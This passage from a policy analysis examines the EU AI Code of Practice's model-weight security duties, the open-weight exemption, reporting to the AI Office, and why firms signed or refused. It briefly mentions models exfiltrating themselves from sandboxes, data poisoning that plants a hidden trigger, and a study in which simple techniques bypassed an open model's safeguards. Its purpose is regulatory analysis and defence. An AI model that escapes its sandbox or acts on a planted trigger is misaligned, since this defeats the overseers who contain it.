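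**Hardened interfaces (Appendix 4.3)** protect against attackers who come through a permitted route. Researchers' tools, testing programs and customer services all need to run the model, and a flaw in any of them could expose its weights. The signatory must authorise only the people and software that need access, and review these authorisations at least every six months. It must also have a security team review each interface for flaws, or use automated reviews as strict as any it uses for other sensitive code.

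The Code also suggests limiting how fast data can leave through an interface. Over an unrestricted connection of ten gigabits a second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in 27 minutes. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying it would take five and a half years, giving the company many chances to notice. The Code sets no figure for this limit. It also requires signatories to restrict how many people may use an interface without these protections, but sets no maximum.

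**Insider threats (Appendix 4.4)** come from people and from the model. The signatory must check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights, and train staff to recognise and report suspicious conduct. The Code does not specify what a background check should cover. A check can catch applicants with false histories, but it does little about employees who are later bribed or threatened.

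Elsewhere, the chapter requires signatories to give independent evaluators deep access to their models, including versions with few safeguards, because a shallow test can miss a dangerous ability. This access increases the number of people who might leak something. The Code therefore applies its background-check requirement to evaluators' access and directs signatories to consider the extra security risk.

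To prevent self-exfiltration, the appendix requires sandboxes for the model itself. These are closed environments, such as virtual machines, where a program can run without reaching the rest of the network. Companies increasingly want models to write and run code on their internal systems, and a strict sandbox makes a model safer but less useful because it limits what the model can access. The Code gives no guidance on how to balance safety and usefulness, though a signatory that loosens the sandbox still has to reduce the risk in some other way. The fourth measure in this part is a check of training data for tampering, since a saboteur could plant examples that teach a model to misbehave when it receives a hidden signal.

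**Assurance (Appendix 4.5)** is meant to check whether the other security measures work. Signatories must run detection software on all networks and devices, keep a security team that responds to its alerts, periodically test the integrity of staff, and give outsiders a secure way to report flaws. They must also use red-teaming and run bug bounties for public-facing systems, both "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks".

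Independent security reviews are also required only "as appropriate", and they carry a second condition. They are meant to provide outside validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company judges its own expertise. A large provider with a strong security department could conclude that it never needs an outside review. *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers*, an article in the trade magazine Security Management, lists regular external reviews, frequent red-teaming and competitive bug bounties among the requirements but mentions none of the conditions. Three of the appendix's five uses of "as appropriate" are in this part, so the Code is least firm about the measures that would reveal failures in the others.

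### How the AI Office finds out

The AI Office learns about a signatory's security mainly from the Model Report, which the signatory must provide for each model by the time the model reaches the market. Measure 7.3(3) requires the report to describe the Security Goal, all the security measures in place, and how those measures meet the Goal, and to justify any substitutes. The AI Office can therefore check the reasoning step by step, from attackers to defences, instead of relying on a bare statement that security is adequate.

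Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to add any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. A signatory that used no outside evaluator to test the model's abilities must justify the omission, but the measure requires no such explanation for the lack of an outside security review.

Measure 7.7 lets a signatory deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and receives an interim version on time. The interim version must contain the company's reasons for releasing the model and any major changes in the risk landscape, but it can omit the description of security. The delay matters more for security than for other subjects because a model can be on sale for up to three weeks before the AI Office learns which attackers its developer planned for.

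Signatories may not redact trade secrets in the copy they give the AI Office, and officials must keep what they receive confidential. Signatories may redact information only because of a national security law that binds them. Such laws differ between countries, and the Code neither lists them nor gives the AI Office another way to examine what a company has removed. For example, an American provider that had learned from its government about foreign attempts to steal its weights might be unable to tell the AI Office. Measure 1.4 requires unredacted access to the Framework, with no exception for national security, but a Framework describes security only at a high level.

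Measure 7.6 requires signatories to update a model's report whenever they have reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risks, such as a serious incident or near miss. They must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have stayed the same. This exception works better for assessments of what a model can do than for security, because attackers improve and defences can weaken even when the model does not change.

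The public receives much less. Measure 10.2 requires summaries of Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and companies can remove details that would help attackers or reveal sensitive commercial information. CSET criticised these limits for significantly reducing outside scrutiny of companies' safety and security. Some secrecy about security is sensible, since a full description of the defences would help attackers. A company could publish its Security Goal without that danger, because the Goal only names attackers, but the Code does not specifically require it to.

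### When a model no longer needs protection

Commitment 6 exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the public can download. How long a developer must secure a model therefore depends on how quickly open-weight models overtake it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open models were behind on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. If that gap stayed the same and a signatory released the world's most capable model on 1 January 2027, open models would match it around 4 April 2027.

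A cybersecurity index gives a later date. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used the research group Epoch AI's index of hacking and related skills, and found that GLM-5.3, the top open model, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months before. On that measure, open models would catch up between 1 July and 1 August 2027. The same sentence in the Code would therefore require about twice as long a period of protection on the cyber index as on the other index, where it would require about three months.

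Even on Raschka's index, protection would probably last longer than the headline figure. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open model appeared. The exemption also applies only once an open model surpasses the closed one. Raschka identified Fable 5.1 as the first closed model to match or exceed Kimi's score, so on this index it was not inferior to Kimi and had no exemption after 93 days. Weights also exist before a model's release, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A company that finished training three months before release would have to guard the weights for those months too.

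The word "inferior" is hard to apply because models have different strengths. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, in two ways. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular hacking skill, the model performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks, including one that requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, but these tests are closer to what a criminal would want a model to do.

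| Measure of the gap | How far open models trail | When they would match a model released on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka: general ability, December 2026 | 93 days | About 4 April 2027 |
| AISI: short hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4 months | About 1 May 2027 |
| Lee and Barry: cybersecurity index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 1 July to 1 August 2027 |
| AISI: simulated network attacks, mid-2026 | Just under 7 months | Late July 2027 |

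Test results for a single model can conflict even more sharply. When the Chinese company Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it reportedly beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of how well models find flaws in real software. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. Anthropic could have cited CyberGym to argue that Fable 5 was now exempt, and the AI Office could have disputed this using the other tests.

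The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests may overstate the capabilities of the models that are catching up. A signatory that wants to claim the exemption would therefore have an incentive to use public tests.

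The Code does not specify whether "capabilities" means average ability, every ability, or only the dangerous ones. Its glossary does specify that Commitment 6 compares single versions of models, so a company cannot use a weak version of its model to exempt a strong one. The company also cannot add up the abilities of several open models, because its own model must be inferior to at least one of them.

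Samwald and colleagues could have used a stricter test for the security exemption. Appendix 2 of the same chapter lets signatories do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the assessed model on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible differences. The signatory must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and justify the claim in its Model Report. Commitment 6 contains none of these conditions, and a signatory that relies on the security exemption has no specific duty to justify it in the report.

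The most defensible reading is to compare models on the abilities behind the chapter's four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. Under a recital, signatories are to interpret every measure in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, and an open model that writes better essays does not make a stolen hacking tool less dangerous. On this reading, the slowest of the four comparisons determines when protection can end, so the cybersecurity figure of six to seven months would be a minimum for a leading model.

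Governments already make such comparisons. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release but was significantly less capable than the best closed US models. The AI Office could adopt findings like these as a reference. Without such a reference, each signatory makes the first judgement about its own model.

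The exemption matters least to the leading companies, which usually have a newer model on the same computers as the old one and would gain little by relaxing security for the old one alone. It matters more to a company whose best model has fallen behind, because that company can drop the whole commitment. Companies outside the Code largely determine when the exemption applies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists neither Moonshot nor Zhipu as a signatory, but each strong open model they publish shortens the time for which signatories must protect their own models.

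### Why the commitment ends at publication

A signatory must protect a model until its weights are publicly available for download or the signatory has securely deleted them. Security measures can't keep published weights secret, and AISI describes the loss of control as permanent because nobody can monitor or withdraw all the copies.

After that, little may prevent misuse, as GLM-5.3 shows. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks end to end on its own, and restricted access to it because of that ability. GLM-5.3 has strong abilities of the same kind, and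 securing its weights now would protect nobody.

Publishing a dangerous model's weights does not exempt a signatory from its other duties. Commitment 4 allows a model's release only if the systemic risks are acceptable, and Commitment 5 requires safety measures suited to how the model is distributed. Until publication, the weights need the same protection as any others. A leak a week before publication would still be an unauthorised release, and the company could no longer decide to withhold the weights.

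The wording does not specify who must have made the weights available. If a thief stole a leading model and posted it online, the commitment would end for that model, and on a literal reading every weaker model would become exempt too. This follows the logic of the exemption, since criminals could download the better model instead, but one company's security failure would then lower what the Code requires of its competitors.

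### Does the text ask enough against states?

The Code covers foreign intelligence services only through the phrase "other expected threat actors" in Measure 6.1, so a signatory that does not expect a state to attack it can leave states out of its Security Goal.

Commitment 6 requires the risk from theft to be acceptable whoever the thief is, and the company must justify in detail in its Model Report why the remaining risk is acceptable. A company that left out states would still have to explain why it could tolerate the chance of a state stealing its model. By 2026 this would have been hard for a leading company to justify. That April, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

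Critics have a stronger case about what happens after a company names a state as a likely attacker. Appendix 4 gives that company the same 25 objectives as any other. Measure 6.2 obliges it to add whatever else its Goal requires, but the Code neither lists extra measures nor sets a level for them, now that the drafters have removed the reference to RAND's SL4. The AI Office would have to judge from first principles whether the additions were enough.

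The effect on company policy is visible in *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (METR, 2025), which shows what a hypothetical developer might write to follow the Code. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, does not present it as an ideal. An earlier version, whose wording matches the third draft of the Code, required security that met "at least RAND SL3 security goals", with more for riskier models. In the August 2025 version, METR asked for measures that were "robust" and designed to protect against "threat actors". A company could adopt the August wording without deciding whether "threat actors" meant criminals or the Chinese and Russian intelligence services.

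Companies may well prefer to keep it vague. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, observed that OpenAI's framework did not tie its security controls to RAND's levels. CSET objected more broadly that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and that the people affected differ in how much risk they tolerate. This objection is particularly strong for theft by states, because the company saves money by spending less on security, while the public bears much of the harm if a hostile government obtains the model.

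One argument for the flexible design is that nobody yet knew how to build some of the defences that SL4 called for, as the chairs had acknowledged in their third draft. No signatory could honestly have made a binding promise to stop the best intelligence services. If the Code had demanded one, companies might have denied that they expected such attacks or refused to sign. A fixed level would also have applied to every company above the Act's compute threshold, including those whose models no state is likely to want to steal. Samwald and colleagues point out that the Act requires measures to be proportionate to the risk.

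Flexibility can also raise the standard without an amendment. As models improve, more attackers will want them, so a Goal that was reasonable in 2025 may be too narrow by 2027. Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, praised the text as very comprehensive in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. His praise was for the chapter's overall approach to risk management and does not settle whether the provision on states is strong enough.

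In their statement on the final text, the chairs asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and for emergency updates in exceptional cases. They also asked the AI Office to issue continuing guidance on how to comply as the technology changed. Such guidance could fill the gap on state attackers without amending the Code, for instance by describing the models for which a company should expect an attack by an intelligence service.

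The defenders are right that the Code should not prescribe defences that nobody can build, but that is a weaker reason for letting companies choose whether to count states as attackers. The drafters could have required every frontier provider to include states in its Security Goal and explain how far its defences would hold against them, without setting a required level of protection. Companies would still have chosen their own methods, and the AI Office would have had comparable answers from all of them. Under the current text, the AI Office has to challenge each company's expectations separately, and national security law may prevent it from seeing the intelligence behind those expectations.

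## July and August 2025: who signed, who signed in part and who refused

The AI Office asked companies that already had general-purpose models on the EU market to sign the Code before 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's duties began. That gave them about three weeks from publication to decide. Companies can still sign at any time, and the European Commission confirms in its FAQ that signatories may also withdraw at any time.

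### What a signature buys

A company signs the Code by having a senior executive complete a form. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the signature as a signal that the company intends to adhere to the Code. The security duty binds the company whether or not it signs, and under Article 55(2) a signature changes only how the company can show that it has met that duty.

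Companies could rely on the Code only once the authorities had judged it adequate. The Commission published its opinion on 1 August 2025, and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, assessed the Code separately. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the Commission's opinion expressly covered the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d).

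"Adequate" here means only that the Code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, under the test in Article 56(6), which MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reproduces. Officials assessed the Code's text, not any company's security. The Commission noted that the Code has no formal performance indicators but accepted this because companies would report on their own measures, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* explains. For security, this meant accepting the removal of the second draft's indicator, which would have measured the share of model weight copies under full protection.

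Signing the Code does not bring the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. No harmonised standard for these duties existed in 2025, so no company had that presumption. If thieves copied a signatory's model weights, the company could show its Security Goal and its measures, but the AI Office could still find them inadequate. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that following the Code is not in itself conclusive evidence of compliance.

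The European Commission described the practical benefits of signing in guidelines published on 18 July 2025. The Commission will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and it may reduce a fine because of commitments they have carried out. Companies that do not sign must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures satisfy the Act. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing. A company that signs only some chapters loses the benefits for the chapters it skips.

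The Commission suggested that a company outside the Code could explain its own measures through a gap analysis, which compares them with the Code's. For security, the company would go through the objectives in Appendix 4 and explain each difference. A signatory does nearly the same when it replaces a default measure, so refusing the Code saves less work than it seems to.

The guidelines also complicate the earlier sum about when signing pays. Let F_out and F_in be the penalties outside and inside the Code, and let R be the cost of answering the extra requests. A is still the extra cost of doing what the Code requires. Signing pays if

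A < (p_out × F_out) − (p_in × F_in) + R

A company might expect a 20% chance of a €200 million penalty if it doesn't sign the Code, and a 10% chance of a penalty reduced to €150 million if it does. Signing would then lower its expected penalty by €25 million, in addition to any savings on paperwork. The Commission published no figure for the reduction, so companies had to guess.

Signing required little of companies at first, especially on security, because the AI Office accepted that the cybersecurity measures might take time. The European Commission wrote in its FAQ that the AI Office would not necessarily treat a signatory with unfinished measures as having broken its commitments, and would assume good faith. The FAQ included no deadline for finishing them. A company with weak security could sign in July 2025 and face no fine for at least a year, so a signature from that summer is poor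 evidence of how well a company was protecting its model weights.

Signatories later gained some influence over how the AI Office interprets the Code. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) describes a group, chaired by the AI Office, in which signatories discuss how to apply the commitments and can comment on draft guidance. Most signatories joined. Because much of the security chapter depends on words such as "regular" and "appropriate", a company might value membership in the group more than a reduced fine.

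### Twenty-six names, then twenty-one

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced 26 signatories and, separately, xAI, which had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Kroet (2025), in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, highlighted Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. Most of the others were small, and the security commitments applied to a company only if it had a systemic-risk model or volunteered a model.

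The European Commission does not identify which signatories have such models. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI clearly did. Amazon and Mistral probably did, but neither disclosed enough about its training for outsiders to check by calculation. Microsoft mostly sold OpenAI's models at the time and introduced a large model of its own, MAI-1-preview, at the end of August. The security chapter therefore mattered, or would soon matter, to about seven companies, which fits the drafters' guess of 5 to 15. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* also referred to a handful of companies.

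The list has since become shorter.

| Date of the Commission's list | Full signatories | Change since the previous list |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | |
| 17 April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA added |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | Eight names gone, AI Studio Delta added |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | None |

The eight signatories that disappeared from the list between April and August 2026 were Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. Re-inventa seems to be the company that the first list called Re-AuditIA. None of the eight is known for developing a large model.

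The European Commission's page gave no reason for the drop from 26 to 21 signatories. The companies may have withdrawn, or the AI Office may have removed businesses that do not develop general-purpose models. The names were gone by 1 August 2026, the day before the Commission could start imposing fines, so it is plausible that the list was tidied up before enforcement. A company without a general-purpose model had little to gain from staying on it. Every large developer that signed in 2025 was still listed in September 2026, so the drop is not evidence of a change in frontier developers' commitment to security.

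### Why the leading developers signed

Mistral was the first leading developer to agree to sign the Code, and OpenAI became the second on 11 July, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Only a week earlier, Mistral had joined other European companies in asking the Commission to pause key parts of the Act for two years. The two positions are compatible if Mistral wanted a delay but, failing that, preferred the Code to proving compliance on its own. As a French company that sells to European governments, Mistral also has more reason than most to stay on good terms with Brussels.

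OpenAI made its promise to sign conditional on the AI Board's approval of the text. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI wrote that signing "reinforces" safety measures it had pioneered over several years, and pointed to its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks from 2023. If that is accurate, the Code required little that was new. Most of the statement concerns business. OpenAI said that EU countries were among its top markets, announced a European expansion, and said that it had applied to join consortia for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". It wanted things from European governments that refusing to sign might have put at risk.

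Anthropic also presented the Code as an extension of its existing practice, saying that the Frameworks the Code requires "build upon" its own Responsible Scaling Policy. It mainly asked for flexibility, and gave the example that it had recently "clarified" which attackers were covered by its ASL-3 Security Standard, the level of protection it applies to its more dangerous models. That May 2025 revision had narrowed the standard by excluding sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Measure 6.1 of the Code requires every Security Goal to cover insider threats, so the Code was stricter on this point than Anthropic's own policy.

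Google had the most reservations of the companies that signed in full. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets also bears on security, because a Model Report gives the AI Office a description of the company's defences with no right to remove trade secrets. Although Google did not make this argument, a regulator that holds such descriptions for every leading developer is itself worth attacking.

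Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters on 18 July that the company would probably sign but still needed to read the documents (Foo, 2025, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*). He welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry.

None of these companies publicly objected to the cost of protecting model weights. Any reservations they raised were about copyright, speed, confidentiality and flexibility. The simplest explanation is that the security commitments added little cost for them, either because they were already doing much of the work or because they expected the AI Office to accept their existing measures. It is impossible to tell from their statements which reason applied. It is also impossible to tell how much the prospect of fines mattered, since a company that signs out of fear of a regulator has no reason to announce it.

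*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The Commission had deliberately made refusal less comfortable, but "forcing" is too strong, since one of the largest of those companies had publicly refused two weeks earlier.

### xAI takes one chapter

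Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, announced on 31 July that it would sign the Code's safety and security chapter, the day before the Commission published its list of signatories. Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quotes the company's post, in which xAI said that it "supports AI safety". xAI also said that other requirements in the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were "clearly" an over-reach. It did not reply when Reuters asked whether it would sign the remaining chapters, and it still had not signed them in September 2026.

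xAI's choice is the best evidence available on whether security costs kept companies away. If they had been xAI's main worry, it would have signed the transparency and copyright chapters and left out this one. It did the reverse, accepting the chapter with the background checks, the encryption and the outside testing.

Copyright is the better explanation, and the one xAI gave. The copyright chapter commits signatories to respect website owners' instructions to crawlers, avoid known piracy sites and handle complaints from rights holders. These commitments could restrict a company trying to catch up with larger rivals by training on as much text as possible. Musk had also publicly agreed, in April 2025, with a call to "delete all IP law", so he had reasons of both principle and commercial interest to reject the chapter. Neither explains why xAI also left out the transparency chapter, which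 is mostly a documentation form. Presumably it did so because of its general complaint about innovation.

The signature is a much less clear indication of xAI's security. A company with strong defences would have found the chapter easy to sign, as would one that did not expect anyone to check. Fines were a year away and the AI Office had promised to assume good faith, so both kinds of company would have acted the same way in July 2025, and only their later conduct could distinguish them.

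### Meta refuses everything

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July that the company would not sign. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote in a statement quoted in Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures, which he did not name, that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

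Kaplan's claim about scope is weak for security. Commitment 6 stays close to Article 55 and recital 115, and by July the drafters had removed the most far-reaching parts of the security text, such as the protection of algorithms. His claim is more plausible for the rest of the Code. For example, the safety chapter generally expects independent outside evaluators, which Article 55 does not mention.

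His complaint about uncertainty has more support. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the final Code gave less detail than earlier versions on how companies should design their risk frameworks, and found the result unclear. But staying out doesn't remove the uncertainty, because Meta still has to meet the "adequate" standard, with even less guidance.

Kaplan also said that Meta shared the concerns of 45 European companies that had criticised the rules. Mistral, one of the companies that had asked for a pause, signed the Code.

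Several other explanations are possible, and Meta's refusal of all three chapters helps distinguish between them. The guidelines published on the day of Kaplan's statement refer to opting out of individual chapters, and xAI did so two weeks later. A company that objected only to the cost of security could have signed the transparency and copyright chapters.

Security would in any case have cost Meta little for the one model that had clearly crossed the Act's threshold, Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta had already published its weights in July 2024. The model has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Commitment 6 would have covered the weights of a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still unreleased. But Meta could afford the same protection as Google, and in 2023 it had promised the White House that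 it would invest in protecting unreleased weights.

Copyright exposure seems an incomplete explanation for Meta's refusal to sign. Authors in the United States had accused Meta of training on pirated books, and French publishers and authors sued it in Paris in March 2025. But Anthropic and OpenAI were also fighting copyright suits, and both signed the copyright chapter. A company concerned mainly about copyright would also be more likely to refuse one or two chapters, as xAI did, than the whole code, as Meta did.

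Meta also publishes its models' weights, and a company built around open models might well dislike having to show, before each irreversible release, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The European Commission's definition of open source is no reason to refuse, because it applies to Meta whether or not it signs. The definition excludes Llama because Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain separate permission. Mistral signed even though it also publishes weights, and OpenAI released two open-weight models on 5 August, within a week of the list's publication.

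Meta's European business was also large enough to matter, supplying more than a fifth of its revenue in 2024. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, about $4.9 billion on Meta's 2024 figures, even if the company earns almost nothing from Llama in the EU. But Meta could not have expected to pay anything soon, because fines were a year away and models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply.

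The remaining explanations, legal caution and bargaining, are both consistent with refusing the whole Code. A cautious lawyer might advise against signing any list of commitments that a regulator or an opponent in court could later quote. A company bargaining with Brussels would publicly refuse the whole Code and complain about the direction of European policy instead of particular clauses, as Kaplan did. Meta was already in dispute with the Commission, which had fined it €200 million under the Digital Markets Act in April 2025. Kaplan had been threatening to refuse since February.

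Meta's other choices suggest that it has no general objection to voluntary promises. Fourteen months later, AI executives signed what Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) calls a "morally binding" accord, and Reuters reported in December 2026 that Meta was among six companies that had agreed under it to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors. Companies can use the Code, but not the accord, to prove compliance with a statute that carries fines. This difference favours the view that Meta was resisting European regulation as such. It doesn't show whether Meta refused for tactical or legal reasons, because either would lead a company to prefer promises that no regulator can enforce.

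### The absence of Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek

Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the European Commission's list of signatories in August 2025, and they were still not on it in September 2026. These large Chinese developers did not announce a refusal or state their reasons for not signing, so evidence about those reasons has to come from their models and their dealings with European regulators.

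The security chapter may not have applied to some of the companies that did not sign. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Qwen3-235B, one of Alibaba's largest open models at the time, comes to about 4.8 × 10^24, less than half the threshold. The Commission could have designated either model on other grounds, and Alibaba also sold closed models whose training it did not describe. Even so, it would be wrong to read these companies' absence as a refusal to protect model weights.

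Open publication further reduced the value of signing. DeepSeek and Alibaba released these models under permissive licences that, unlike Llama's, seem to meet the Commission's definition of open source. If such a model poses no systemic risk, its provider is exempt from the documentation duties that the transparency chapter helps companies to meet. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. By signing, it would therefore mainly be committing to the copyright chapter, which xAI called an over-reach.

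DeepSeek's response to an Italian regulator also made it seem unlikely to sign a voluntary code. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked how the company handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

Alibaba is different because it has a large European business, with around 100 million EU users on its shopping site AliExpress. In June 2025, a month before the Code appeared, the Commission made a set of commitments about AliExpress legally binding under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Alibaba had offered them during a formal investigation. The company will evidently make commitments to the Commission when a case is open against it, but in the summer of 2025 nobody could open a case under the AI Act's rules for models.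 Baidu, which earns nearly all its money in China, fits the "small EU business" explanation best.

Politics may also matter. Seventeen Chinese companies, including all three discussed here, signed AI safety commitments from a Chinese industry association in December 2024. Like Meta, they seem more willing to make promises at home. They might also hesitate to send a European regulator a full description of their defences, and Chinese law might restrict what they could send. Nothing the companies have said or done shows whether they had these concerns or were simply not interested.

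A company's nationality is a poor predictor of whether it signed. Nvidia is not on the list either, although its Nemotron-4 340B is well above the threshold. The model has 340 billion weights and was trained on 9 trillion tokens, which works out to 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

### What happened when Twitter left another code

A large American company had already left a voluntary EU code shortly before binding rules began to apply. Twitter was one of 34 organisations that signed the strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation in June 2022. Elon Musk bought the company that October, and it withdrew from the code in May 2023. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, responded that Twitter could run but couldn't hide, because the Digital Services Act would apply from 25 August.

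The Commission did follow up, but slowly. It sent the company, by then called X, a formal request for information in October 2023, opened proceedings in December and issued preliminary findings in July 2024. It fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, two and a half years after the withdrawal.

The Commission fined X for a misleading system of verification badges, an inadequate public archive of advertisements and a failure to give researchers access to data, not for leaving the disinformation code. X had withdrawn from the code's commitments on the last two, but the law then required them in another form. The Commission was still investigating the broader and vaguer question of whether X was doing enough against the manipulation of information. No one can show that the withdrawal made the investigation more likely. The October 2023 request followed the spread of violent and false material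 after the Hamas attack on Israel, and the Commission might well have sent it to a signatory.

Unlike Twitter, Meta broke no promise, because it never signed the AI Code. Twitter also faced enforceable law within three months of leaving, while Meta had more than a year before it did. The Digital Services Act treats refusal more severely than the AI Act does. One of its recitals allows the Commission to consider an unexplained refusal to join a code when deciding whether a platform has broken the law. Recital 117 of the AI Act instead recognises that providers may choose not to rely on a code.

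Neither Musk's xAI nor Meta opposes every European code. xAI signed the security chapter even though it owned X by July 2025 and was therefore in a dispute with the Commission. Meta was still a signatory of the disinformation code when that became part of the Digital Services Act's system on 1 July 2025, less than three weeks before Kaplan's announcement. Each company seems to decide case by case, so the content of a code and what the company stands to lose by refusing it matter more than its general attitude to Brussels.

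X's experience suggests that a company that has not signed the AI Code first risks enforcement over duties that are easy to check. An official can see whether an advertising archive works, but it is far harder to prove that a platform's efforts against disinformation are insufficient or that a developer's cybersecurity is not "adequate". A non-signatory that notifies its models on time and answers the AI Office's letters could operate for a long time before anyone tests its cybersecurity.

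## August 2025 to July 2026: a year of duties without fines

The AI Act took effect in stages, which left a year without enforcement. The duties on providers of general-purpose AI models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to demand documents, test a model or order changes applied only from 2 August 2026. Legislators also delayed fines for these providers until that day.

At first the duties covered only models released on or after 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, so that model had to comply immediately. xAI had released Grok 4 in July and had until August 2027 to make it comply.

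Ignoring the duties for a year was still risky. Security is a continuing obligation, so a company with inadequate defences on 2 August 2026 would be in breach on the first day the Commission could act. This gave companies a reason to prepare during the year, but nothing stopped them from leaving the work until that summer.

### Talks between the AI Office and providers

During the year, the AI Office received information from providers and held what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", which aimed to improve how providers assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission describes these talks as a "first tool of choice" for checking compliance and answering providers' questions.

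Little else about the talks is public. In its account of them, the Commission does not name the companies that took part, give an example of a practice that changed, or mention security. Security probably came up, because the Code treats it as one of its two main ways to reduce systemic risk. The Commission refers to "providers" rather than signatories, so Meta may have had such talks too.

In confidential talks, a company can describe a weak point to officials without revealing it to attackers, and in a year without fines it could do so without risking an immediate penalty. But it also knew that the same office would soon be able to demand documents, so it had a reason to keep quiet about any problem it could not fix in time.

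The Commission planned to continue the talks after August 2026, perhaps more intensively, and to use its formal powers where talks were not enough, which is the order the enforcement pyramid prescribes. If the pyramid's theory is right, the talks of 2025 and early 2026 were less effective than the same talks would be a year later, because the AI Office could not yet escalate.

### What a compliant framework would contain

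METR updated its example framework for a hypothetical developer in November 2025. The new version is a useful checklist for judging what real companies published. It covers assessing risk, setting risk tiers, reducing risk, testing models, monitoring them after release, reporting to the AI Office, allocating responsibility and revising the framework.

The security section begins with a Security Goal that names the attackers the developer aims to defend against. The developer then sets out specific measures for its current risk tier and for higher tiers, and acknowledges the limits of its defences.

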